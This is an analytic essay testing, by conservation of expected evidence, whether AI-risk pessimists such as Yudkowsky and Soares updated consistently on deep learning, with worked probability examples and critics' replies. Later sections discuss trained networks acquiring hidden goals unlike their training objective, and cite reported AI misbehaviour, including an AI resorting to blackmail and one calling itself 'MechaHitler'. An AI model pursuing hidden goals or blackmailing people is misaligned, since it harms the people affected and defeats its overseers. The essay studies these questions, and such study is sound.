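# Did AI pessimists update consistently on deep learning? A test by conservation of expected evidence

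## The rule on expected evidence and how it applies to AI paradigms

Some people who study artificial intelligence think that AI systems far more capable than humans would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, and several of them add that the outlook grew worse when deep learning became the way to build AI. If the success of deep learning was bad news, the success of another approach would have been better news, so anyone who held this view consistently must have been prepared to become more hopeful had events gone differently. Critics doubt that the pessimists ever were. Conservation of expected evidence, a theorem of probability, offers a way to test this doubt because it requires the expected shifts toward pessimism and optimism to balance.

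### The paradigms and the pessimists

A paradigm here is a general way of building AI. Deep learning, the paradigm behind today's leading systems, uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on numerical weights, billions of them in a large system. Engineers start with random weights, run the network on examples, measure an error or a reward, compute which small change to each weight would improve the score, make those changes, and repeat the process an enormous number of times. People write this procedure but not the weights it produces, and it is hard to work out from the weights why the network does what it does.

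In symbolic AI, the older rival to deep learning, builders write down rules and representations that other people can read. The expert systems of the 1980s consisted of definitions and if-then rules, and the Cyc project set out to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

A system is legible if people can see, by inspecting it, how it works and why it acts as it does. Symbolic programs are the obvious example, but legibility comes in degrees, and a system can be legible without hand-written knowledge. For example, a machine could learn most facts for itself but store its beliefs in a known format, choose actions by a known method and rank outcomes by a formula that its designers wrote. People could understand how such a machine works even though it would hold more facts than any one person could read.

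That formula would be an explicit goal, meaning one that designers write into the system. Deep learning has no obvious place to put one. Engineers choose the error or reward that steers training, but the resulting network may pursue something else that happened to score well. Getting a trained system to pursue its training objective is the problem of inner alignment. An explicit goal might avoid that problem, but designers would still have to pick the right goal and ensure that the system kept it while modifying or rethinking itself, a property researchers call reflective stability.

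The pessimists are people who think that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would almost certainly lead to catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad. Superintelligence is AI that far outstrips humans at practically every intellectual task. The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares of the same institute.

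### The theorem

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim. Let H be the claim that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and let E be some observation that may or may not come. Then:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E)

P(H) = P(E)P(H|E) + P(not-E)P(H|not-E)

The first line holds because E either happens or does not. The second rewrites each term using only the definition of conditional probability, under which P(H and E) equals P(E) times P(H|E), the probability of H given E.

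The theorem becomes a rule about changing one's mind if a person who learns E adopts P(H|E) as their new credence in H. Hanti Lin's *Bayesian Epistemology*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the standard procedure, called conditionalization. The person lowers their credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to one. The left-hand side of the theorem is then the person's credence today, and it must equal the right-hand side, which is the average of their possible future credences, each weighted by its probability.

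Statisticians knew the result long before anyone applied it to AI. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, gives its other names as the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. The name used here comes from Yudkowsky, whose 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* opens with the witch trials of the seventeenth century. The priest Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of condemned women, recorded that the judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a virtuous one, since witches were said to pretend to virtue. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Someone watching a single trial would hear only one of these arguments and might find it plausible, but Spee had seen them all used. Yudkowsky argues that the judges' reasoning was a mathematical error as well as an injustice, because if a good life raises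 the probability that a woman is a witch, a bad life must lower it. He concludes that people can only seek evidence to test a theory, not to confirm it.

The pessimists' best-known figure helped formulate the standard that critics apply to him, so he can hardly object that it is foreign to his thinking. The critics are in effect charging that he has come to reason about paradigms as Spee's judges reasoned about witches.

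### A worked example

Suppose that, before deep learning succeeded, someone thought superintelligence would arrive by one of two routes. They gave a legible route a probability of 0.6 and deep learning a probability of 0.4. They put the probability of catastrophe at 0.7 if the world took the legible route and 0.95 if it took deep learning. Their overall probability of catastrophe at that point had to be 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.42 + 0.38 = 0.80.

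| Winning paradigm | Probability | Estimate afterwards | Change | Change × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 0.4 | 0.95 | +15 points | +6 |
| Legible route | 0.6 | 0.70 | −10 points | −6 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the changes cancel, as the rule requires. This imaginary pessimist can truthfully say that deep learning made things worse by 15 points, because a legible route would have made them better by 10.

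The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is in this example. It is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. The probability of the deep learning route is 0.38/0.80 = 0.475 given catastrophe and 0.02/0.20 = 0.10 given a good outcome, so the likelihood ratio is 4.75. Multiplying the prior odds of catastrophe, 4 to 1, by 4.75 gives 19 to 1, which is again a credence of 0.95.

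### What the rule allows and what it rules out

The rule does not require any paradigm to be safe. In the example, the "good news" is a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. Nor does the rule require most outcomes to be good news. Suppose a pessimist also considers a third route, evolutionary methods, in which programs compete and the best-scoring ones are copied with variations. The pessimist gives symbolic AI a probability of 0.3, with a 0.7 chance of catastrophe on that route. The corresponding figures are 0.4 and 0.95 for deep learning, and 0.3 and 0.9 for evolutionary methods. The prior estimate of catastrophe is then 0.86. Deep learning raises it by 9 points and evolutionary methods raise it by 4, while symbolic AI lowers it by 16. This pessimist could consistently treat two of the three paradigms as bad news, so finding a second paradigm that a pessimist also disliked does not by itself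 show inconsistency.

The theorem also allows people to predict which way their minds will probably change, though it is often misread as forbidding this. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Demski 2019) gives the example of someone who already believes a universal law. A counterexample could appear at any moment and destroy the belief, but it probably won't, so the person can confidently expect to believe the law slightly more tomorrow. The size of each change times its probability has to balance, so a likely small rise offsets an unlikely large fall. For AI paradigms, suppose deep learning has a 0.9 probability of winning and a legible paradigm has 0.1, and that the probability of catastrophe is 0.95 with deep learning and 0.5 with the legible paradigm. The prior estimate of catastrophe is then 0.905. A win for deep learning raises it by only 4.5 points, while a win for the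 legible paradigm would have cut it by 40.5. How much deep learning's win should have changed anyone's estimate therefore depends on how probable a legible paradigm looked beforehand.

What the rule does exclude is expecting to rise whichever paradigm wins. Take a person at 0.80 who would go to 0.95 on deep learning and to 0.85 on a legible route. No weights on 0.95 and 0.85 average to 0.80. With the probabilities of the first example the average is 0.89, and that should have been the estimate all along. The inconsistency has a price, at least in principle. Such a person would accept $80 today for a ticket that pays $100 if catastrophe comes, and would later pay $95 or $85 to buy the ticket back, losing money in either case. (Nobody would collect on this particular ticket, but the sure loss shows that the credences do not fit together.)

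Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.9 under every AI paradigm violates no law of probability. But for that person, learning which paradigm won doesn't change the probability of catastrophe, so it is false that deep learning made the outlook worse. A pessimist who wants to claim that it did has to name an alternative paradigm that would have lowered the probability.

Demski points out that the alternative to observing something is failing to observe it, which covers more than observing its opposite. In 2012, for example, the alternative to seeing neural networks succeed included seeing nothing succeed for another decade, as well as seeing a rival paradigm succeed. Pessimists who treated deep learning's breakthroughs as bad news should therefore have become slightly less pessimistic with each year that passed without one.

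A person whose credence in catastrophe is 0.98 can rise by at most two points, because credence stops at 1. Yudkowsky makes the same point about confident theories in his essay: success can raise confidence in them only slightly, and failure must lower it a great deal. If the person at 0.98 receives evidence exactly as strong as in the first worked example, a likelihood ratio of 4.75 moves the odds of catastrophe from 49:1 to about 233:1, and the estimate rises to 0.996. The legible route, with a likelihood ratio of 0.58, would have lowered it to 0.966. The two outcomes are now 3 points apart, compared with 25 for the person at 0.80. A near-certain pessimist may therefore regard deep learning as strong evidence while their published estimate barely changes. Percentage points are a poor guide to whether such a person has updated, and likelihood ratios are better where they are available.

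### Overall and conditional estimates

So far "the estimate" has meant the probability of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence. People also quote an overall figure, the probability of catastrophe by some date, and the two can move separately. If catastrophe requires superintelligence, the overall figure is the probability that someone builds it by that date multiplied by the conditional estimate. Suppose progress in deep learning raises the probability of superintelligence by 2050 from 0.5 to 0.8, while the conditional estimate stays at 0.9. The overall figure then rises from 0.45 to 0.72, even though nobody has learned anything about whether deep learning is more dangerous than other paradigms.

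Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gives an everyday example in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, crediting the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think it 80 percent likely that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. Any waterfall has a 10 percent chance of being large enough to kill you, so your risk of death is now 8 percent. You think it 80 percent likely that you will travel the first mile without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10 percent. Your estimate of the risk if there is a waterfall stays at 10 percent throughout. You can therefore expect to grow more worried about something you think probably won't happen, without breaking the rule.

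The success of deep learning suggested both that powerful AI would come sooner and that it would come in an illegible form. Only the second bears on the dispute over paradigms. A pessimist may reply that shorter timelines leave less time for safety research and so make superintelligence more dangerous. This is a reasonable claim about the conditional estimate, but it needs its own argument, and to be consistent the pessimist would have had to count slow progress as good news. In the conditional version of the test, the 0.4 weight for deep learning is the probability that it is the route to superintelligence, given that somebody gets there, rather than the probability that it succeeds at commercial tasks.

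### Changes of mind that come from arguments

The theorem as derived above applies to how people update on observations. People also change their minds by thinking, and much of the literature on AI risk consists of arguments that its writers had not thought of a few years earlier. Someone who first understood the inner alignment problem in 2018, say, might have become much more pessimistic that week without observing anything new about the world.

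Philosophers have long known about this difficulty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lin illustrates it with Einstein, who in 1915 worked out that general relativity implied a long-known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Einstein was right to become more confident in the theory, even though the data were at least fifty years old. One common solution is to count the implication itself as what he learned. This fits poorly with the standard theory, which assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of every claim. A related problem arises when someone learns of a theory they hadn't considered. Suppose a person has considered only two theories, with credences in the ratio 1 to 2, and then learns of a third that deserves as much credence as the first. The ratio becomes 1 to 2 to 1, and credence in the first theory falls from a third to a quarter. This happens without any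 new observation, and the earlier credences could not have allowed for it. A pessimist could offer a similar defense if deep learning had been an unimagined possibility, but neural networks had been around for decades before they succeeded, so the defense has limited scope.

The broader defence, that the change came from new arguments, deserves more weight, but it does not fully exempt anyone from the rule. *Logical Induction* (2016), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper that Soares co-wrote, describes an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. Its "No Expected Net Update" theorem shows that the probability this reasoner gives a statement today approximately equals the probability it expects to give that statement at a chosen later date. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017),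 a shorter paper on the same construction, explains that such reasoners do not expect their future beliefs to be wrong, on net, in any particular direction. The approximate rule therefore applies to new arguments as well as new observations. However, the error shrinks to zero only in the long run, and the proof guarantees nothing about a particular belief on a particular day, let alone about a human being. Still, it would be odd for Soares or Yudkowsky to reject the spirit of the result, which is that someone who expects the next ten years of argument to be bad news on balance has reason to be more pessimistic already.

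Yudkowsky has urged people to do just that. In an essay on forecasting when advanced AI will arrive, he described learning more about a subject, changing his view, and then realizing that almost any specific fact would have moved him in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) works through the algebra and finds that this doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, because a person who notices such a pattern in advance should shift their present credence until the pattern disappears. The advice is sound, and it also means that if a pessimist finds that every paradigm looks worse than expected on inspection, the earlier expectation was faulty.

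### When predictable updating is an error

Carlsmith's essay is mainly about people who make the opposite mistake, staying calm about AI until they see it and then becoming alarmed. In his central example, someone is 80 percent sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be alarmingly intelligent, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it is not. The coherent estimate today is 42 percent. This person can consistently be 80 percent confident that their estimate will rise, because the likely rise of 8 points is balanced by an unlikely fall of 32. They would be inconsistent if they said 18 percent today, on the theory that an alarming model would justify only 20 percent, and then jumped to 50 on seeing one. Carlsmith says he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65 percent chance that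 the relevant kind of advanced system would arrive, which implied about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if it did. On reflection he expected to be much more worried than that when he saw such systems, and he soon more than doubled his overall estimate.

He also gives a limit that can be applied without a full list of outcomes. The chance that a credence will ever grow to x times its present size is at most 1 in x, because otherwise the high outcomes alone would pull the average above today's value. The limit also applies to the credence that catastrophe will not happen. A person at 0.98 on catastrophe has 0.02 on its absence, and so should give at most a 10 percent chance to ever falling to 0.80 and at most 4 percent to ever falling to 0.50. Someone who is nearly certain should therefore expect to change their mind substantially only rarely. Someone who was at 0.5 twenty years ago could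 coherently have given a chance of up to 51 percent to being at 0.98 today, so a history of growing pessimism is weak evidence of a fault. How that person would have updated if events had gone differently is stronger evidence.

Carlsmith illustrates his complaint against the pessimists' side with a conversation from 2018, in which a worried researcher would accept empirical evidence as grounds for alarm but only theoretical argument as grounds for comfort. This violates conservation of expected evidence: if an experimental result would raise the estimate of danger, its absence must lower that estimate, by a little if the result was unlikely and by a lot if it was likely. Carlsmith allows that some dangers give no warning until shortly before they arrive. A person who believes this about AI may stay worried through years of good behaviour, but cannot then also treat bad behaviour as strong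 confirmation.

The rule has limits because it assumes that one's later credences will be better informed than one's present ones. Someone with a phobia of flying who knows that a crash will seem more likely once the plane is in the air has no reason to adopt that fear on the ground. Philosophers discuss this assumption as Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, according to which one should defer today to the credences one will have tomorrow. Spohn (2023) treats it as well established that the principle holds only under restrictions. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that even predictable shifts of opinion, including political polarization, can be rational, while *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the orthodox view. Neither exception helps the pessimists much, because they regard their later views as better informed than their earlier ones and are unlikely to attribute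 their alarm to a phobia.

Carlsmith insists that his own 5 percent estimate was too low, and that the right response was to admit the mistake and raise the estimate, without letting loyalty to the old number limit the increase. Similarly, anyone who was inconsistent in treating every paradigm as bad news either began with an estimate that was too low by their own standards or later reacted wrongly to one of the paradigms, and the theorem cannot determine which.

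## The critics' case that pessimists read every paradigm as bad news

Critics made the charge of inconsistency most forcefully in 2025, after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die, and they emphasize that engineers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part. Reviewers who knew Yudkowsky's older writing pointed out that he had reached much the same conclusion when he imagined quite different machines.

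### The charge in the critics' words

*More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk, gives the fullest version of this case. Collier calls herself a rationalist and counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI. She complains that Yudkowsky and his co-author are "persistently unable to update their priors" (a prior is the credence someone holds before new evidence arrives). She writes that Yudkowsky's blog posts from around 2008 describe hand-coded AI, and that for years he doubted neural networks had much potential, a mistake he has since admitted. The new book is about neural networks, which differ from those imagined machines in almost every technical respect, yet she writes that the pair "come to the exact same conclusions they always have".

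Collier's best example is Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that engineers who grow an AI should expect it to have strange values, because they can't put morals into it by hand. She answers that Yudkowsky also expected strange values in 2006, when he assumed that engineers would craft AIs. On her account, he thought at the time that an AI's values would shift suddenly as it improved itself into a superintelligence. If that argument is sound, it applies to any superintelligence, and it hardly matters how engineers built the simpler systems before it. She adds that growing an AI might even help, because today's systems learn from human writing and so take in human values and ways of thinking.

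She also finds the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". The book cites Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage at a New York Times journalist, as an example of an AI that grew into an alien shape. It does not mention that developers have since made such outbursts extremely rare, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by the time of her review.

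The philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks AI takeover is much less likely than the authors do but still an enormously important risk, was disappointed for a similar reason. In a short review, he wrote that he had hoped for a worldview with "meaningful updates in light of the latest developments in ML and AI safety". He thinks sudden large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely, which would give people time to study systems of roughly human ability, and to use their labour, before anyone builds a strong superintelligence. He also objects to the authors' comparison between training and evolution, because engineers can train AIs to pursue the same goal in unfamiliar surroundings, which evolution never tried to do with its creatures.

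Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open by remarking that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They write that Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor predicted that such capable systems would be so easy to make friendly, and that when evidence seemed to go against the pair, they replied that their theories were "always compatible with the new evidence". Barnett and his co-authors think that whether the pair were reinterpreting their old claims or the claims had always been too vague to be proved wrong, the theory explains events only after they happen.

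Matthew Barnett made a related argument in a 2025 LessWrong discussion of George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), in which one chapter imagines machines that outdo humans and replace them without ever being conscious. A reader was surprised at how well Eliot had anticipated modern fears, and Barnett concluded that if the core reasons for expecting doom could be stated in 1879, they do not rest on facts about deep learning. Someone who put the chance of doom at 5 percent on abstract grounds and raised it to 95 percent after seeing deep learning could fairly call deep learning the main source of their worry, but someone already at 95 percent on abstract grounds alone could not.

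### Three accusations

These complaints mix three accusations: that the pessimists' estimate of catastrophe did not move, that it moved the wrong way, and that it would have risen whatever happened. The table applies each accusation to the pessimist in the first worked example, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.80 when deep learning had a 0.4 chance of winning and a legible route had a 0.6 chance.

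| Accusation | Estimate if deep learning wins | Estimate if a legible route wins | Compatible with 0.80 beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Wrong direction | 0.95 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Always worse | 0.95 | 0.85 | No |

A pessimist's estimate can coherently stay almost the same if the likelihood ratio is close to one. With a ratio of 1.05, the odds go from 4 to 1 to 4.2 to 1, and the estimate rises only from 0.80 to 0.808. An estimate can also stay the same because large pieces of evidence cancel. If the opacity of neural networks doubles the odds of catastrophe and their training on human writing halves them, a pessimist who updates on both ends up back at 0.80. An unchanged estimate is therefore weak evidence that someone ignored the evidence.

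The accusation that pessimists updated in the wrong direction is about likelihoods. A critic might reverse the pessimist's estimates, putting the chance of catastrophe at 0.70 under deep learning and 0.95 under a legible route. The critic's prior estimate was then 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.85, and deep learning's victory lowered it to 0.70, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.41, compared with 4.75 for the pessimist. Both obey conservation of expected evidence, so only facts about neural networks can settle which of them is wrong.

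Only the always-worse accusation describes a breach of the theorem, and it is the one that would put the pessimists alongside Spee's judges.

### Sorting the critics' claims

Collier's main complaint, that the conclusions of 2006 and 2025 are the same, accuses the pessimists of not updating. But the same words can describe different probabilities. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.90 if engineers craft superintelligence and 0.98 if they grow it. In ordinary speech, both mean that we would almost certainly die, but the odds are 9 to 1 and 49 to 1, so learning that superintelligence would be grown would count as strong evidence for catastrophe. Collier gives no figure for either year. *My take on What We Owe the Future*, an essay from 2022, lists Soares at above 77 percent for AI doom by 2070, but that number can't fill the gap because it is an overall estimate and isn't comparable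 to the book's conditional claim.

The critics disagree on whether the estimate moved. In the discussion of Eliot, Barnett said that as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had long warned of a significant risk but began arguing for a high probability of catastrophe only around the time deep learning emerged. If Barnett is right, Yudkowsky made a large update, and its direction needs defending.

Collier's point about growing is harder to answer. Writers who think crafted and grown superintelligence are equally dangerous cannot consistently offer growing as a reason for alarm. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms agrees with Collier that the essential dynamics of superintelligence do not depend on an architecture. Harms explains that the book discusses current systems partly because readers know them and partly because they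 show how little researchers understand of what they build. Harms says this lack of understanding is not the only reason alignment is hard, but is a massive one for today's AI. So growing serves partly as an illustration and partly as evidence. Using it as evidence commits Harms to thinking that AI that people understood would be at least somewhat safer.

Harms also disputes Collier's history. As Harms remembers it, Yudkowsky's older argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a process that would arrive at them. He never thought that sudden value shifts were the whole problem. An argument that self-improvement warps any values applies equally to every paradigm, and so gives a likelihood ratio near one. But if the problem is that designers do not yet know what to write, they might learn, and a legible paradigm would then give them somewhere to write it.

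Harms also gives an example of a changed argument. Yudkowsky used to stress that an AI might get nearly all human values right and fatally miss one or two. He recently explained that the new book makes less of this because current technology is too poor to get that close. This is an update in the pessimistic direction, and it fits the wider reply from MIRI's side that deep learning added a second layer to an older argument. It counts against the accusation that pessimists did not update, but it does not answer the critics' other accusations.

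Collier's remark about human writing is an example of the wrong-direction accusation, and so is *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms*. It argues that many very high estimates of extinction risk came from a time when people could barely conceive of an advanced AI that was not a perfect maximiser, a machine that scores every outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected score. It says fears of extinction should have eased once deep learning produced capable systems that do not obviously work like that, though it concedes that today's systems may have hidden goals that become dangerous later. This is a substantive argument about what neural networks are like, so a pessimist who rejects it may be mistaken, but rejecting it does not make them incoherent.

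MacAskill accuses the pessimists of failing to update, but he also implies that they should have become less worried, since he thinks the developments were on the whole reassuring. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues replied that the situation looks far more dire than it did in 2010, so they too disagreed about whether the developments were good or bad news. MacAskill's point about leaps concerns the pace of progress, which could have been gradual or sudden under any paradigm.

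All three accusations appear in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett and colleagues. If a theory fits every observation equally well, no observation should change anyone's confidence in it, so an estimate based on it can be coherent without being supported by evidence. A commenter on a crosspost of the essay defended the pessimists by arguing, roughly, that many arguments about AI risk are logical rather than empirical, and that there are good reasons to expect the worrying behaviour only once systems are very capable. That is a fair defence of leaving an estimate unchanged, provided, as Carlsmith notes, that those who rely on it don't also cite the bad behaviour of current chatbots as strong confirmation.

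In online material accompanying their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of AI misbehaviour, including an AI that resorted to blackmail and another that called itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues respond with a wrong-direction accusation. They argue that the behaviour was distinctly human, since Hitler was a real person, so the list supports the opposite theory. They then quote the pair as saying that an AI's professions of friendliness are "just not very much evidence about its internal state", because developers trained it until it said such things. Together, the two passages come closest to the always-worse accusation, because they portray Yudkowsky and Soares as counting bad behaviour in favour of their theory without counting good behaviour against it.

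Some of this asymmetry is legitimate. Suppose that training yields a polite chatbot with probability 0.99 if its underlying drives are good and 0.95 if they are alien, since trainers reward politeness in both cases. A hostile chatbot then multiplies the odds of alien drives by 0.05/0.01 = 5, while a polite one multiplies them by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Each polite chatbot must therefore lower the odds slightly, and 17 independent ones would halve them. Real chatbots are far from independent, because companies train them in similar ways, so the true effect is smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote "not very much" evidence rather than none, which is consistent with the theorem, though a reader may fairly ask how they took that small amount into account.

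Barnett's argument from 1879 is more about reasons than numbers. Its two extreme cases are sound. Going from 5 to 95 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 361, so anyone who did that because of deep learning is alarmed almost entirely because of it. But there are many cases in between. If someone was at 80 percent on abstract grounds and deep learning raised that to 95, both contributed to their alarm. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci believed in flying machines without understanding aerodynamics, but that this doesn't show the Wright brothers' confidence in their aeroplane had nothing to do with technical details.

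Pessimism might also have come from something other than deep learning. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to another critical review, Harms attributes it to many years of enormous effort spent looking for solutions and finding none. That failure is also evidence, and conservation of expected evidence applies to it too. A researcher might think it 50 percent likely that the alignment problem is tractable, and expect a decade of work to solve a tractable problem with probability 0.6. The chance of success is then 0.3. If the decade passes without a solution, the probability that the problem is intractable rises from 0.50 to about 0.71, whereas success would have cut it to zero. This researcher could grow steadily more pessimistic while deep learning took over, for reasons that had little to do with deep learning. How much the failure should change anyone's estimate depends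 on how good the search was, which an institute's own staff are poorly placed to judge.

Collier later narrowed her charge. In the comments under Harms's reply, she wrote that she would agree if the authors said there was an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. She rejects their certainty that nothing anyone now plans can work. She may well be right that they are overconfident, but overconfidence doesn't imply inconsistency.

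### Different people, and people who left

Reading every paradigm as bad news counts against someone only if the same person did all the reading. A critic who combines premises from different people can assemble a position that none of them holds. Collier writes that both authors failed to update, but she also says Soares joined the institute in 2014, so the 2006 conclusion was Yudkowsky's. Harms reports being more optimistic than Yudkowsky, as are some others at MIRI. Duncan Sabien, who also works there, described Yudkowsky as fairly agnostic about how people would achieve superintelligence, but added that nobody should take this as an authoritative statement of Yudkowsky's views.

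Two people who each update consistently can look inconsistent as a group. Suppose one is the pessimist who goes to 0.95 if deep learning wins and 0.70 if a legible route does, and the other has those numbers reversed. Whichever paradigm wins, one becomes alarmed and writes about it while the other relaxes and turns to something else. Readers who remember the warnings but not who wrote them will conclude that pessimists see every paradigm as bad news.

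The word "pessimist" causes a further problem because it groups people by their current views. Suppose that 100 researchers all put the probability of a bad outcome from AI at 0.80 before deep learning succeeded. Sixty found its success reassuring and fell to 0.70, while forty found it alarming and rose to 0.95. The average is still 0.80, but a survey of researchers who are now above 0.90 would include only the forty who think deep learning made things worse and leave out the sixty who were reassured.

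The direction AI took did reassure some people, though the known cases are milder than this. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, explained in 2022 why he had grown more hopeful. A few years earlier, the most likely path to advanced AI had seemed to be training agents from scratch on games, which would have given them little information about human values. Language models start with a great deal of it. A participant in the discussion of Eliot said their estimate of the risk was moderately lower than it would have been had they not looked at modern AI. Language models had made them somewhat more optimistic, and the later return to training on long tasks had made them somewhat less so. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher whose objections to Yudkowsky come up later, put his own estimate at around 5 percent, but that does not show it was ever much higher. None of the three is known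 to have started out nearly certain of catastrophe. Their cases show that deep learning could lower a worried person's estimate, but not how many former pessimists it converted.

This kind of selection weakens the case against pessimists as a group, but not the case against any individual. If Yudkowsky would have grown more pessimistic whichever paradigm won, the criticism applies to him even if other people would not have.

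### What the critics would need to show

To prove the always-worse accusation, a critic needs three estimates of AI risk from the same person: the one they held before deep learning succeeded, the one they hold now, and the one they would have held if a legible paradigm had won. The critics discussed here do not supply the third for either Yudkowsky or Soares. Collier comes closest, because Yudkowsky was thinking about the alternative in 2006. But his bleak verdict on crafted AI shows only that he thought it dangerous, while the accusation requires that he then thought it more dangerous than AI overall.

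People seldom write such numbers down, so critics will mostly have to rely on comparisons between paradigms. Older comparisons are more reliable, because once a paradigm has won, people can easily misremember having preferred another. Sabien, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, recalls him calling some approaches less doomed than others and saying that a particular architecture might make reliable alignment possible. If that is right, Yudkowsky had in mind an alternative that could lower his estimate, but a dated statement of his own would be much better evidence.

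Critics could also examine what a pessimist's views implied. If Yudkowsky held that rapid self-improvement ruins any values, however carefully designers wrote them, then he was committed to a likelihood ratio near one and could not consistently call deep learning bad news on that ground. To accuse him of reading every paradigm as bad news, critics need a further argument, also from Yudkowsky, that a legible paradigm would have been worse than he expected. Even then, they would have to rule out a third approach that he would have welcomed.

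## The pessimists' case that deep learning was worse than the alternatives

Pessimists answer that catastrophe is more likely if people grow a superintelligence than if they engineer one. If so, the success of deep learning was bad news in the sense the theorem requires. A reader who replied to Collier's review explained this reasoning more plainly than the book does. The reader thinks Collier missed that the argument had changed. Yudkowsky's early work dealt with one layer of difficulty, and deep learning then added another.

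### The two layers

One of the pessimists' older worries is that a machine lacks reflective stability, and so might revise its goals as it improves its own thinking. Collier thought this worry depended on a sudden leap to superintelligence. According to the reply, it depends only on learning to think better in the ordinary way humans do all the time, as when someone reasons about what they value and drops an ambition they started with.

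The older layer also includes bias from imperfect search. A learning machine has to search for explanations of what it observes, and it can't check every candidate. If its search method favors some kinds of explanation, its beliefs and plans will be skewed in ways nobody chose. In the extreme case, the search finds a subprogram that has its own goal and does well on the machine's internal tests while steering the machine toward that goal.

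According to the reply, enough understanding and careful design would solve both problems. That was the aim of agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on how an ideal reasoner would work. For a while, MIRI also worked on designs intended to avoid the problems.

The newer layer is inner alignment. According to the reply, this problem will almost certainly arise when people grow a system instead of engineering it, but that doesn't mean it can't be solved. Reflective stability also remains a problem, and failure in either layer is enough to ruin the outcome. Yudkowsky became more pessimistic because of the added layer, according to the reply.

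Yudkowsky confirmed this in a 2023 interview. He had expected people to build intelligence out of several specialized parts, somewhat like the brain's visual cortex, but making neural networks bigger worked first. He said this "makes everything a lot more grim" because the programs people write keep getting simpler while what the networks learn gets harder to understand.

### Where training comes between intention and goal

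Suppose someone writes a chess program by hand, with a formula that scores positions and a procedure that looks several moves ahead and picks the move leading to the best score. The formula is the program's goal. If the program keeps throwing away its queen, the programmer can find the line that values queens too low and change it. The formula may be a poor measure of a good position, but the program uses it directly to choose moves. People who engineered a superintelligence this way would still have the hard problem of writing a formula for a good future and making sure the machine kept it, but that problem belongs to the older layer of the pessimists' argument.

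In deep learning, the trainer chooses the network's layout, the examples, the score and the procedure that adjusts the weights. According to Kraus's (2025) review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, the book compares engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will turn into behavior. The book's online supplement contrasts modern AIs with handcrafted software (*Resources for Chapter 2*).

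The trainer turns an intention into a score, the training procedure keeps whatever weights raise the score, and the network acts on whatever drives those weights produce. The extra step is from the score to the drives. Many different drives could earn the same score during training and then lead to different behavior in new surroundings.

Yudkowsky's fullest statement of this argument is MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons for pessimism from 2022. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for one simple measure, how many copies of their genes they passed on, but produced creatures who care about other things and use contraception. The book makes the same point with ice cream and Doritos. Yudkowsky infers that training hard on an exact score doesn't create a mind that pursues that score. He adds that nobody has a general method for putting a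 particular goal into a network or checking that it is there.

*AGI Ruin* argues that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals. False beliefs cause a network to make wrong predictions, which lower its score, so training pushes it toward the truth. But a wrong goal doesn't lower the score as long as it leads to the right behavior in training. Yudkowsky concludes that as AI systems become more capable, their abilities will carry over to new situations better than their good behavior will.

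Yudkowsky also doesn't think that pleasant conversation reveals much about a network's goals. In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that training on human writing would give an AI something like human psychology. Yudkowsky answered that an actor doesn't become the character he plays, and that a network trained to predict everyone on the internet has to switch between many characters. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement likewise distinguishes the machinery needed to be one person from the machinery needed to predict many.

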